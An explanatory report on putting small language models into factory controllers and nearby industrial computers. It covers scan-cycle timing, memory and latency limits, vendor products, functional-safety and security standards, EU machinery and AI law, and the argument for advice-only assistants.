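# Small Language Models in Factory Controllers and Other Industrial Devices: Reliability Requirements, Failure Modes and Assurance

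## Factory controllers, small language models and the tasks that join them

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a fixed program and sets motors, valves and other outputs. PLCs run bottling lines, presses, ovens and water works. A small language model is a language model small enough to run on local hardware, usually with tens of millions to roughly ten billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Makers of factory equipment have begun to combine the two in products where the model may explain a fault to a technician, change a machine setting when an operator asks, or write the program that the PLC then runs.

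A PLC gives the same outputs for the same inputs, on time, for years, while a language model produces text that is usually right. Engineers draw different conclusions from this. Some would let the model only advise a person, who then decides. Others would let it act within limits that conventional equipment enforces. Others think testing and analysis can make the model itself trustworthy enough to rely on. Much depends on where the model is used, because its mistakes reach the machine by different routes when it runs inside the controller, runs on a computer beside it, or writes the controller's program at an engineer's desk.

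### The scan cycle

Factories once built control logic from relays, so changing the sequence of operations meant rewiring them. Dick Morley developed the first programmable logic controller (PLC), the MODICON 084, in 1969 because General Motors wanted something more flexible. *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups* (Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and describes how a current Siemens controller, the S7-1500, runs its program. The PLC first copies the states of its physical inputs into a reserved area of memory called the process image. It then runs the program using that copy, transfers the results to the physical outputs, and begins again.

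One such pass is called a scan cycle and usually takes milliseconds. Because the program works from a copy of the sensor readings, a sensor that changes during a pass can't give it contradictory readings, and the program sees the change on the next pass. The length of a pass depends on the work in it. The S7-1516, a model in the same family, takes 10 nanoseconds to perform an operation on a single bit, so a 10-millisecond cycle can fit about a million such operations. A loop in the program delays everything else until it finishes. If a pass exceeds its time limit, the PLC enters a Stop state and halts all tasks. On the S7-1516, engineers can set that limit up to 6 seconds.

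The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines five programming languages for PLCs. They range from ladder diagrams, which look like relay wiring, to Structured Text, which looks like Pascal. Controllers stay in service for a long time because replacing one means stopping production and testing everything again. Many factories still run Siemens models that are decades old.

### From the sensor to the office

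The usual map of a plant's computers is the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and others drew up at Purdue University around 1990. Level 0 is the physical process with its sensors, motors and valves. Level 1 holds the PLCs. Level 2 holds the equipment people use to monitor and control a machine: operator panels, or human-machine interfaces (HMIs), and supervisory systems (SCADA) that gather data from many controllers. Level 3 holds the systems that run the plant as a whole, including production schedules, maintenance records and data archives. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and company networks.

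Levels 0 to 3 make up the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. A buffer zone with firewalls normally separates them from the office networks. The time available to act depends on the level, from milliseconds for a PLC to seconds for an operator at a panel and hours for a production planner. Functions that protect people often run on separate safety controllers, which have their own reliability grades, called safety integrity levels.

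Software on the upper levels commonly reaches the values inside a PLC through OPC UA, an open communication standard. The PLC, or a gateway in front of it, runs an OPC UA server, which presents chosen controller variables as named nodes, each with a data type, a current value and access rights. A client program logs in and can browse the nodes, read them, request a message whenever one changes, and write to those it has permission to change. A written value goes into the controller's memory, and the PLC program uses it from then on. The server can refuse a client without permission or a value of the wrong type. Checking whether a value is sensible, such as 180 degrees for an oven that is half open, is left to the PLC program, which does so only if someone wrote a rule for it. By default, the program treats a number from a language model exactly like one that an operator typed.

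Siemens sells supervisory software, WinCC OA, that receives machine data through OPC UA and other protocols and connects to language models such as Claude and Gemini. Those models run in the cloud, and interest in small models comes largely from plants that will not send their data there.

### From a sentence to a command

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Surrounding software picks one, often the one with the highest score, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The software repeats this until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit. A thirty-token answer therefore takes thirty runs, one after another.

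The hobby project llmOS shows the process on a small scale. Its model has 2.85 million parameters, well below the usual range for small language models, and runs on an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller (a complete small computer on one chip). The model turns the sentence "if pin 1 goes high, turn off pin 2" into the rule `ON GPIO1=1 DO GPIO2=0`, which a conventional rule engine carries out from then on. Before the model chooses each token, the software removes every candidate that would break the rule language's grammar or name a forbidden pin. The output is therefore always a valid rule, but it may be the wrong one, since `GPIO3=0` would also be grammatical.

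Larger models reach other software through tool calls, which are structured output specifying an action for that software to take. A developer gives the model a list of available tools and their arguments. To lower oven 2 to 180 degrees, the model might produce `write_value(node="Oven2.Setpoint", value=180)`. This call is text and has no effect on the oven by itself. An ordinary program has to parse it and send the corresponding OPC UA write. Any check on the command belongs in that program or in the PLC. Several products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models.

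### The arithmetic of memory and time

Model developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so eight billion parameters take 16 GB. Quantization rounds the parameters so that they can be stored with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so the software divides the parameters into groups and stores a scale factor for each group, then multiplies the coarse values by that factor when it uses them. At 4 bits, eight billion parameters take 4 GB, plus a little for the scale factors. The trade site IIoT World puts one popular 4-bit format at about 0.56 bytes per parameter, which would make 4.5 GB, in a factory hardware guide that discloses help from AI tools. The rounding also changes the model's behaviour to some degree.

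A model's size limits its speed, because a conventional model has to read all its weights (its stored parameters) from memory to produce each token. The Jetson Orin NX, an NVIDIA module common in factory computers, has a memory bandwidth of 102 GB a second, and IIoT World rightly identifies bandwidth, more than raw computing power, as what governs token speed. At roughly 100 GB a second, a model with 4 GB of weights can produce at most 25 tokens a second, or one every 40 milliseconds. A 30-token command therefore takes at least 1.2 seconds, enough time for a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle to complete 120 passes.

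| Model | Weights | Time per token, at best | 30-token command | Scan cycles of 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 16 GB | 160 ms | 4.8 s | 480 |
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 40 ms | 1.2 s | 120 |
| 1 billion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 GB | 5 ms | 0.15 s | 15 |

These times are lower bounds because they leave out reading the prompt, which may include machine data and several pages of a manual. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and 500 tokens of it would add 20 seconds in the middle row. Faster memory reduces the times proportionally, so a graphics card with 1,000 GB a second would cut the 1.2 seconds to 0.12, which is still twelve cycles. Some designs are exceptions to the rule because they read only part of their weights for each token.

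The PLC keeps scanning while the model generates a command, and a conveyor running at half a metre a second moves 60 centimetres in 1.2 seconds. Unless something fetches fresh values, the command is based on the machine's state when the prompt was sent. IIoT World allows less than 10 milliseconds for a safety interlock (a rule that blocks an action unless stated conditions hold) and assigns that job to dedicated controllers. It allows 1 to 3 seconds for an assistant that helps an operator find a fault. A model of this size is therefore fast enough to converse with an operator but too slow to run within a scan.

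### Explaining, changing, programming

Explaining alarms and manuals is the least risky of the three tasks. The operator asks what an error code means, the model produces an answer from the documentation, and a person decides what to do. In late 2024 Siemens reported using such an assistant on the soldering machines in its Erlangen electronics factory, where it explains error codes in plain language and suggests fixes based on manuals and spare-part lists. Mitsubishi Electric (2025) announced a language model for manufacturing that runs on edge devices, meaning computers at or near the machine.

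It is not always clear where this task ends. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*, an assistant from a German maker of PC-based controllers, also monitors process values, prioritises faults and reduces false alarms. It can do this without writing to the controller, but an assistant that ranks and filters alarms influences which ones a technician looks at, and a person may never assess an alarm that it wrongly demotes.

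Turning an operator's request into a controller change is a bigger step, because the model's output leads to an action. In Beckhoff's demonstration video *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations* (2025), a person programs an industrial robot by voice, and agents using MCP translate the words into executable steps. Beckhoff states that the responsible specialists review, confirm and approve all AI-generated results before execution, and that customers can choose between cloud and local models. Without that approval, the same software would act on the robot with no person in between, and removing the approval may take only a change to one setting.

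A model that writes controller programs finishes its work before the program runs, so it can take a minute to produce an answer without delaying the machine. Engineers can read, simulate and test the program before loading it, but any fault they miss stays in the program and recurs in every scan that meets its conditions.

Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, measured part of this task on Mitsubishi controllers, whose dialect of Structured Text differs from that of other makers. They gave each of several model set-ups 100 programming requests and ran the resulting programs through Mitsubishi's own compiler. In one set-up, they trained a local model further on synthetic Mitsubishi examples and added passages from the documentation to its prompt. Its programs compiled in 86% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-5, a far larger cloud model, with the same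 kind of help. Without the extra training, the local model's rate was 25%.

The local model was DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite. It has about 16 billion parameters, which puts it above the small range, though it uses only about 2.4 billion of them for any one token. In quantized form it needs 10 GB of video memory, which a good engineering laptop has. The set-ups that searched for documentation passages were not fully local, because the search used an OpenAI embedding model, which is a cloud service. Without the search, the success rate fell to 73%. A program that compiles may also still behave incorrectly, for example by opening the wrong valve.

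### What exists in late 2026

On 3 December 2026 Rockwell Automation (2026), a large American maker of PLCs, announced a demonstration with NVIDIA in which an AI agent generates PLC code without a cloud connection. The agent uses Rockwell's adapted version of NVIDIA's open Nemotron model. The agent runs alongside Studio 5000, the software engineers use to program Rockwell's controllers, on an industrial PC with a graphics processor (GPU) or on an NVIDIA RTX Spark. Another program, OpenShell, isolates the agent and blocks its access to any file, network or system not approved for the task.

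OpenShell limits what the agent can reach, which helps against leaks and sabotage but doesn't affect whether the generated code runs the machine correctly. The companies have not yet given results for code quality, safety validation, latency or uptime, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026). They also did not suggest that the code goes to a live controller automatically. Rockwell expects to sell FactoryTalk Conductor, the product that manages these agents, from the first quarter of 2027. Bosch Rexroth and the chip maker AMD plan a similar agent that works at the machine, writing PLC code and configuring the machine's axes, according to *Bosch Rexroth* (2026), an October report on the German engineering site ingenieur.de. The older Siemens assistant for engineers also writes PLC code, but Siemens built it on a GPT model in Microsoft's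 cloud.

The only evidence that language models run on operator panels is the vendor's own claim. In November 2025, Rockwell Automation (2025) announced that Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a model with nine billion parameters, works on HMI panels as well as on desktop computers and servers, including ones with no outside connection. Rockwell did not say which panels or give speed or accuracy figures. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take 4.5 GB, so a panel that holds them is in effect a capable PC with a touchscreen. Alternatively, a panel could display answers from another computer.

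The esp32-ai project, from July 2026, is at the far end of the scale. It runs a 28.9-million-parameter model on the same kind of microcontroller as llmOS. The chip costs less than ten dollars, according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*, and the model generates 9.88 tokens a second on it. The weights would take nearly 60 MB at 16 bits. Quantizing them to 4 bits reduces this to 14.9 MB, still far more than the chip's 512 KB of fast memory. The developer therefore put 25 million of the parameters in a lookup table in slow flash storage. For each token, the chip reads only about six rows of the table, or some 450 bytes. The core that does most of the model's reasoning has 556,000 parameters.

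The model takes about 100 milliseconds, or ten scan cycles, to generate one token. It continues children's stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old but cannot answer questions or follow instructions. It is good evidence that ten-dollar hardware can generate text, but no evidence that such hardware can run a useful factory assistant.

The terms "embedded", "at the edge" and "on the machine" in product announcements can therefore mislead. For a model that can hold a conversation about a fault or write a program, they mean a computer next to the machine, generally one with a GPU. Rockwell's demonstration ran on such hardware, and Siemens planned to bundle its offline assistant with an industrial PC. AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processor has up to 16 cores and, according to IIoT World, draws between 45 and 120 watts, similar to a PC processor.

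### What already runs inside PLCs

Some PLCs do run machine learning models, but these are not language models. Zamora-Arranz and colleagues programmed linear regression, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network directly in Structured Text on an S7-1516. To keep the scan cycle short, they split the calculation across several cycles, with the PLC performing a set number of steps in each. They also list older examples, including a neural network on a Siemens S7-300 series controller that sorted marble slabs by shade, and a detector for attacks on a desalination plant.

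A classifier of this sort takes a fixed number of readings, performs a fixed number of operations and returns a number or a category. An engineer can calculate its maximum running time in advance and list every category it can return. A language model repeats its calculation for each token it generates, the number of tokens varies, and there are too many possible outputs to list.

A conversational model is too large to run within the controller's scan. In the same study, the S7-1516 needed at best 38 milliseconds to copy a table of 202,500 numbers, or 0.19 microseconds for each. An eight-billion-parameter model needs at least one multiplication per parameter for every token. Even if the PLC could multiply numbers as fast as it copies them, a single token would take about 25 minutes. The weights would not fit either, because the largest data block on this controller family holds 16 MB and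 the model needs 250 times as much. Siemens offers a neural-network module that plugs into the controller's rack, but it runs pre-trained networks on a chip designed for computer vision.

The distinction between running a model inside a controller and running it beside one is starting to blur for a different reason. In November 2026 Rockwell launched LogixEdge, a controller that runs PLC control and ordinary packaged applications together on one industrial PC, according to e-works' *罗克韦尔自动化推出LogixEdge控制器，助力实现软件定义自动化*, the Chinese version of the launch text. The text doesn't mention language models. If a plant installed one there, the model and the control program would share a computer, and their separation would depend on how well the software divides its processor time and memory.

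## Safety and reliability rules that apply to these devices

Most rules for factory equipment are older than language models and depend on what a component does. A program that stops a press must meet very different requirements from one that displays a manual page, even if both run on identical hardware. The strictest requirements come from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective systems that must work when something else goes wrong.

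### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Work under it starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways equipment could injure people or damage the environment, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then reduce the risk until it is tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that applies this method to AI, gives the order of preference for reducing risk. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, add guards and protective devices if they can't, and use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains.

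An electronic protective device performs a safety function, which means it brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For example, the burner control on a gas-fired oven might stick on and start a fire. A separate temperature sensor, relay and gas valve can guard against this. Their safety function is to shut off the gas above 250 degrees, and the safe state is a closed valve and a cooling oven.

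Suppose the ordinary control lets this oven overheat once in ten years, and every overheating would start a fire unless the cut-off worked. If the company accepts one fire in 5,000 years, the cut-off may fail on at most one overheating in 500, a probability of 0.002. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
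|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The column that applies depends on how often the safety function has to act. Up to once a year is low demand, and anything more frequent is high demand. A light curtain on a press is a high-demand device because an operator may interrupt it on every stroke. Under continuous demand, the function keeps the equipment safe during normal running, like a speed limit on a robot that works next to people. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴. A device that fails on one demand in 100 and faces one demand a year allows one accident in 100 years, or about one per million hours.

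The scale stops at 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC (2025) explains in a draft revision of Part 1 that these limits are what fairly complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve.

The once-a-year line matters as soon as a language model can change settings. The probability that a simple device fails when needed is about λT/2, where λ is its rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the time between tests, because a failure goes undetected for half that time on average. If the oven's cut-off has 0.004 such failures a year and is tested annually, the probability is 0.002. If the oven overheats once in ten years, that gives one fire in 5,000 years. But if a model writes the oven's setpoint and its mistakes cause an overheating every month, the oven will almost always overheat between a cut-off failure and the annual test that would reveal it. Fires then approach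 0.004 a year, or one in 250 years, which is 20 times as frequent. The cut-off is still within the SIL 2 band in either column, since 0.004 failures a year is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour.

### Rates for hardware, methods for software

A valve sticks because of wear, dirt or chance. Thousands of identical valves are in service, so a manufacturer can count their failures and state a failure rate. Engineers call these random hardware failures. They can guard against them by installing two valves in series, because both seldom stick in the same month.

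A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, specification or software, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a safety controller's program reads a broken temperature sensor as zero degrees, it will keep the gas on every time a sensor breaks. A second controller running the same program will fail in the same way. The only remedy is to change the design, and the failure rate depends on how often unforeseen conditions arise.

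IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new Part 3 on software, states that the probability of systematic failures cannot generally be quantified. It still lets a developer claim the target failure rate if the work meets all the standard's requirements. These requirements are based on industrial experience and judgement, and they become stricter as the required SIL rises. They cover the whole life of the software, from a written specification through architecture, coding rules and module tests to verification and later changes. The software's resulting grade, from SC 1 to SC 4, is called its systematic capability. A SIL 2 function therefore needs hardware with a failure rate in the SIL 2 band and software with a systematic capability of at least SC 2.

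A wrong answer from a language model is a systematic failure by this definition. Software may pick tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers, but wear doesn't cause that variation, and a second copy of the model has the same learned errors. The remedy of careful development is hard to apply because nobody specified the model's behaviour. According to ISO/IEC, developers of machine-learning functions rely less on specifications and more on data. It is disputed whether enough testing could supply the missing failure rate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still the current edition, lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above.

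### Machines and process plants

Few machine builders work directly from IEC 61508. They can instead use IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current consolidated version of IEC 62061, which deals mainly with safety functions in high or continuous demand. A builder splits the safety function into subsystems and adds up their failure rates. For example, a light curtain with 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, a safety PLC with 10⁻⁸ and a pair of power contactors with 2 × 10⁻⁷ add up to 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. IEC 62061 doesn't cover the design of complex programmable subsystems, so builders buy a certified safety PLC and program it within the limits its maker has set. Adding a language model to the safety function would mean designing a new complex subsystem, and the builder would have to follow IEC 61508 to do so.

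ISO 13849 sets similar rules for machines, including hydraulic and pneumatic controls, and uses performance levels from a to e. A builder answers three questions about each hazard: whether the injury could be serious or permanent, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. An operator who loads a press by hand is often exposed, could be permanently injured and is unlikely to get out of the way in time, so the press needs level e. Like SIL 3, level e requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. Level d corresponds to SIL 2. The builder then has to show that the circuit reaches the required level, based on its structure, the life of its components, its ability to detect its own faults and its protection against one cause disabling both channels. The standard also has rules for developing safety software.

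Refineries and chemical plants use IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. Such a system is a chain of sensors, a logic unit and valves that is separate from ordinary control and acts when ordinary control has failed. Most of these systems' safety functions are low-demand, meaning they are rarely called on to act. Unless the ordinary control system itself meets IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that it causes dangerous situations less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), or credit it as a protective layer with more than a tenfold reduction in risk. Both limits matter for a model that acts through an ordinary PLC. Even if an interlock in that PLC works very well, engineers may credit it with at most a tenfold reduction.

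### Security

The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. A plant owner divides the network into zones of equipment with similar security needs, controls the connections between them, and gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. The levels are based on the type of threat, not on failure rates. Level 1 protects against people who break a rule by accident, and level 4 against well-resourced organisations with expert knowledge of control systems. The requirements cover who can log in, what each user can do, whether anyone has tampered with software or data, which data can leave a zone, how fast the owner notices an attack, and whether the system keeps working during one.

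For a computer that runs a language model beside a PLC, this means its own account with access to only the few values it needs, and no write permission if the model only explains alarms. Such an account limits what an attacker could reach through the model, but it does not prevent the model from writing a wrong setpoint to the oven if the account has permission to change that value. Other parts of the series set requirements for suppliers, including secure development and vulnerability handling.

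IEC 61508 leaves the details of security to IEC 62443, but a draft scope of the new Part 1 of IEC 61508, published by the British standards body BSI, requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised acts in the hazard analysis. In 2025, national cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

### Response time, availability and other plain requirements

Factory equipment also has to meet non-probabilistic requirements, such as a known maximum response time. ISO 13855 uses this time to calculate a light curtain's minimum distance from the danger point, S = K × T + C. K is the speed of an approaching person, 1.6 metres a second for walking. T is the longest time from the interruption of the beam to the machine's standstill, and C allows for an arm that gets past the beam before the curtain trips. Each extra 100 milliseconds moves the curtain back by 16 centimetres.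 If the machine had to wait for a model with eight billion parameters to generate a 30-token command, the delay would be at least 1.2 seconds and would add at least 1.9 metres. The engineer couldn't calculate S unless another program capped the model's time.

Availability is the share of time during which equipment is ready for use. A computer that needs one ten-minute restart a week is out of service for almost nine hours a year, which is an availability of 99.9%. Technicians can tolerate that in an assistant, but if the line can't run without the computer, the restarts stop production 52 times a year.

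The safe state also has to be worked out for each kind of machine. A press is safe when it has stopped and has no power, but a robot that drops a heavy part when its power fails is not safe, and a chemical reactor may need its stirrer and cooling to keep running. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for automation engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation triggers the right response. Teams also have to decide beforehand what a machine does if its model stops answering halfway through a sequence of commands, and an ordinary program has to carry out that response.

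PLC makers commonly rate their controllers for ambient temperatures of up to 60 °C. Processors that run language models heat a closed cabinet considerably, and many of them slow down when they get hot, so the model may respond more slowly in hot weather.

Controllers stay in service for decades, while model developers replace their models within months. A plant that wants to be able to repair its assistant in ten years has to keep the weights, the software that runs them and compatible hardware. The plant also needs change control. IEC 61508 requires an analysis of what a change to a safety system could affect before the change is made, followed by new verification of those parts. The new Part 3 adds requirements for regression testing, which repeats old tests to check whether a change has broken something. For a language model, changes include a new version, a different quantization, an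 edited system prompt and a new set of manuals for it to search. Any such change can alter answers that seem unrelated to it, so it is hard to know which tests an engineer could safely skip.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes closest to explaining where AI fits into these rules. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its classification combines a class of technology with a level of use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

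The class depends on the methods available for reducing risk. Class I is AI that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. Class III is AI for which no known set of methods reduces risk enough. One product can contain components of different classes. The libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and can be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

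A general-purpose language model belongs in class III at present. The report's list of obstacles to verifying AI fits it closely: it has no specification in advance, its behaviour can't be separated into parts, test coverage is limited, and it is unpredictable. But the class depends as much on the available verification methods as on the technology. A convincing way to verify a narrow model with a small set of permitted outputs could move that model to class II without any change to its weights. Those who think the model itself can be assured are in effect arguing for this reclassification.

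The level of use depends on what the AI can affect. At level A, the AI works inside the safety system, where it either makes decisions automatically (A1) or only supports functions such as diagnosis (A2). Level B covers AI used only during development, and is also split by whether the resulting function can make decisions automatically. At level C, the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing how often that function has to act. Level D applies when segregation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent it from having any effect on the safety function.

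The tasks for which plants want small language models spread across these levels. The report doesn't sort them, so the placements below are interpretations.

| Task of the model | Level | Method for class III |
|---|---|---|
| Explains alarms and manuals, with no write access | D, if no one relies on it for safety | Existing standards |
| Ranks or hides alarms that help operators prevent accidents | C | None known |
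| Changes settings that can make a safety function act more often | C | None known |
| Changes settings within limits that rule out such an effect | D | Existing standards |
| Writes an ordinary PLC program | C or D, depending on what that program can cause | None known at C |
| Writes the program of a safety PLC | B1 | None known |
| Decides when to stop a machine to protect people | A1 | None known |

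The class makes no difference at level D, but there is no known method for class III at any other level. The oven's monthly overheating puts its model at level C. The engineers could argue for level D if a rule in the PLC rejected any setpoint above 200 degrees and they could show that no accepted value brought the oven near its 250-degree cut-off. That argument would depend on the rule and the oven, and very little on the quality of the model. The report allows for AI that keeps learning in operation only at level D.

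Segregation is harder when the model and the control program share a computer, as they could on Rockwell's LogixEdge. An annex to the IEC draft of Part 3 covers this problem and distinguishes independence in space from independence in time. The model's software must not be able to overwrite the control program's memory (space) or take processor time the control program needs (time). Running the model on a separate computer is a simpler way to meet both requirements.

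Level B1 looks too strict in one respect, because engineers can review and test a model's program with the usual methods before it runs. IEC 61508 has long treated compilers and code generators as support tools whose errors can end up in the product. The final draft of Part 3 adds an annex on such tools, according to its IEC catalogue entry. In the 2025 draft, that annex called for classifying each tool by its use and for evidence about how its makers developed it or how it had performed before. The draft definitions in Part 4 distinguish checking a tool's output directly, as when an engineer reads the program line by line, from checking it with another tool, such as a simulator. A model differs from a compiler, which translates a program that a person wrote and whose maker can specify what a correct translation is. The model writes a program from a sentence that may not say what should happen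 when a sensor breaks, so reviewers have to look for missing requirements as well as wrong code.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, and the new edition mentions AI in its scope. In the draft of Part 1 that BSI published for comment, the standard applies to software of technology class I. It applies to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is still in preparation. The draft covers class III only in a note, which allows a SIL for the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore offer a computer with a valid SIL certificate, run a language model on it, and have no basis for claiming a SIL for the model's output.

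By contrast, the draft of Part 3 includes class II and class III in the list of software to which the standard applies, with no condition attached, as the BSI consultation text also shows. This is plausibly an editing error, since the drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. The difference has little practical effect, because developers must use Part 3 together with Part 1, and the foreword to the draft of Part 3 limits its treatment of AI to references to outside guidance. That guidance includes TR 5469, which has no method for class III. A developer who relied on the unconditional list in Part 3 would therefore be within the scope of the standard but have no accepted way of meeting it.

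These are drafts from 2025, and the final text may settle the matter. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue still lists Part 1 as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the subject matter of TR 5469 into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part of TS 22440, lists the same three uses of AI and adds the verification of safety functions. TS 22440 is further behind than the new IEC 61508. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A draft at that stage still needs another ballot. The new IEC 61508, whose rule for class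 II depends on TS 22440, could therefore appear first.

### European law

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but following the right ones is the usual way to show that a machine complies with the law. In the EU, the central law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It treats separately sold software that performs a safety function as a safety component. It also requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This restriction applies to an assistant that writes setpoints, whatever technology it uses.

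The regulation has stricter rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An independent body must assess them, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves. Systems of this kind that are designed to work with some autonomy must also record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term ordinarily means that a system changes its own behaviour in use, which a language model with frozen weights doesn't do. Such a model could still fall under the rule on a broader reading, because its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer, and because the rule also includes "partially" self-evolving systems, a phrase that must cover something. The ordinary reading is more natural, but a manufacturer can't count on it until the Commission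 or a court has decided. Even if they adopt it, freezing the weights may not be enough, because an assistant that saves notes from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones does change its behaviour in operation. For most products the question won't arise, because the strict rules cover only systems that ensure a safety function.

The EU AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the new dates given in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems embedded in products under EU safety law. Annex III includes safety components in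 the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the 2027 date would apply to a model used as a safety component in a waterworks.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will be in the Machinery Regulation alone. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write them. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Digital Omnibus also narrows "safety component" to AI systems likely to have a negative impact. The new definition applies from 2 August 2028, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

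Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to this from a trade-union point of view. They describe a forklift whose AI should detect people and brake, but misses a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but that standards can't create protections the law does not guarantee. The Machinery Regulation would still apply to the brake, because it covers every safety function. But they have a point about the missing record, because the duty to record safety decisions is among the rules for self-evolving systems. If a frozen model doesn't count as self-evolving, the forklift's maker may not have to record those decisions.

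The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that can connect to a device or network, which includes PLCs, operator panels and most software that runs beside them. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products to be secure, check the components they build in, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A company that builds an openly available model into a commercial assistant takes on these duties for the whole product. Five years is short compared with the life of a PLC. Every security update is also a change that the plant has to control, which for a safety system can mean repeating verification work.

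### When the role changes and the model does not

Two copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model, running on identical industrial PCs, can fall under very different rules depending on what they do. One reads alarms and manuals and answers a technician's questions. Its maker has to secure the product under the Cyber Resilience Act and make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. No SIL applies, and no independent body has to examine the model. The other reads text descriptions of a camera feed and decides whether a robot has to stop because someone is too close. That is a safety function at level A1. Its maker would need a failure rate in the required band, a systematic capability that nobody knows how to show for class III software, and quite possibly an independent assessment.

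A plant engineer can move the maintenance assistant from the easy role towards the hard one just by giving it permission to write to the PLC. This changes the machine, and if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs additional protective devices, the Machinery Regulation treats it as a substantial modification. The plant then takes on a manufacturer's legal duties for the affected part of the machine.

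An assistant's role can also change without any new permission. A technician at a stopped press may ask the assistant whether it is safe to open the guard, and act on the answer. The vendor's manual may forbid this, but the hazard analysis still has to cover it because it is reasonably foreseeable misuse. An assistant with no write access is therefore at level D only if a lock keeps the guard closed until the press has stopped, regardless of the assistant's answer.

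## The case for advice only, with a person deciding

The simplest way to keep a language model's mistakes from reaching a machine is to give the model no control over it. An assistant without write access can recommend lowering an oven to 180 degrees, but the setpoint doesn't change until an operator enters the new value. Similarly, an engineer can treat a generated PLC program as a draft to read, test and load by hand.

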